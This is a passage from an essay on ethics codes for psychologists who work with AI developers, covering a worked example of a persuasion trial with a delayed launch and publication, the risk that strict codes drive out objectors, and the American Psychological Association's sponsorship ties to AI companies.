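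The new model moves opinions 3.5 points further than the current one, with a 95 percent range of 1.75 to 5.25 points. The share of its claims that are accurate falls from 84 to 76 percent. The psychologist recommends postponing the launch until the company has fixed the accuracy, but the head of product launches on schedule. The psychologist writes a one-page memo with the figures, the recommendation, the decision and the date, and sends it to the head of product and the company's risk team. Taking a copy home might breach the contract, so the memo stays on the company's systems. An outside assessor with enough access could later ask for it.

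The psychologist does not report the company to anyone. A less accurate and slightly more persuasive chatbot is a good reason to object, but not an emergency, and other people at the company may have weighed the same evidence honestly and disagreed. This would change if the psychologist learned that a colleague had told a regulator that the trial found no difference between the models. The memo recording the psychologist's failed objection would then be evidence that the colleague's statement was false.

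The company uses its full delay, and the paper appears on 30 May. In it, the psychologist names the sponsor and the review board, describes the publication terms, declares the shares and states that the company held the paper for 90 days. The psychologist publishes the instructions given to the models and the overall results, but shares the rated conversations only with researchers who apply for them, because the conversations would be most useful to anyone training a manipulative chatbot. Someone may still copy the instructions for a dishonest campaign. The psychologist would regret that, but would not have broken any obligation on the list.

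### Losing scrupulous people

This psychologist was lucky in their employer, because a company that disliked the conditions could have hired someone who asked for none. If that happens often, a code will remove the people most likely to object from these companies. The American Psychological Association's limits on work at detention sites show that such rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Carll reports that the association's council considered letting psychologists provide mental health care at sites where detainees lacked US constitutional protections, but postponed the decision because the issue was complex and the rule was hard to word. In the meantime, detainees who wanted a psychologist's help may have gone without it.

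A rule that kept psychologists away from companion chatbots could have the same effect on lonely users. This is a good reason to keep the list of refusals short and rely more on conditions that delay the company by a few weeks and require it to pay some fees. Those conditions are easier to accept, and if most applicants ask for them, a company cannot avoid them by hiring someone else.

Getting better terms from AI developers depends on many people asking, and new graduates are in the worst position to go first. A code could help them by separating what every member must do from what members should request. Every member could tell participants who is funding the research, declare any shares they hold, and refuse to run covert experiments. Only well-known researchers can expect to negotiate a right to publish, so the code could require others to ask for one and disclose the answer. A graduate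 who is refused and takes the job anyway would still be following the code.

### Lending respectability

Companies can also advertise their connections to a profession. OpenAI published *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) on 6 August, the day the psychologists' convention had scheduled its session on the draft code. The two organisations plan to write guidance for parents and clinicians and to bring teenagers, families and school psychologists together to discuss AI. OpenAI added that it works with more than 260 mental health experts, but that number doesn't measure how often their advice changes a product. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, said the aim was to make sure that psychological knowledge "reaches the people building these systems", which is a good reason to take part.

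A banner on the American Psychological Association's *Editorial Fellow* page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI. The association may therefore have to judge the conduct of psychologists at companies that support its work. It was in a similar position with the Defense Department when it wrote its interrogation guidelines. There is no sign that AI companies have influenced the ethics code. The December 2024 draft came out well before OpenAI's announcement, but the next draft will come after it.

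The association could reduce the suspicion by following its own draft standard on conflicts of interest, under which psychologists disclose sponsorships and corporate incentives. It could publish what each company gives and receives, and keep anyone with ties to those companies off the task force. A code could also be less useful as advertising if it required members to report the conditions their employer refused, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's refusals of access. A paper does little for a company's respectability if readers learn on the first page that the company would not allow an outside review.
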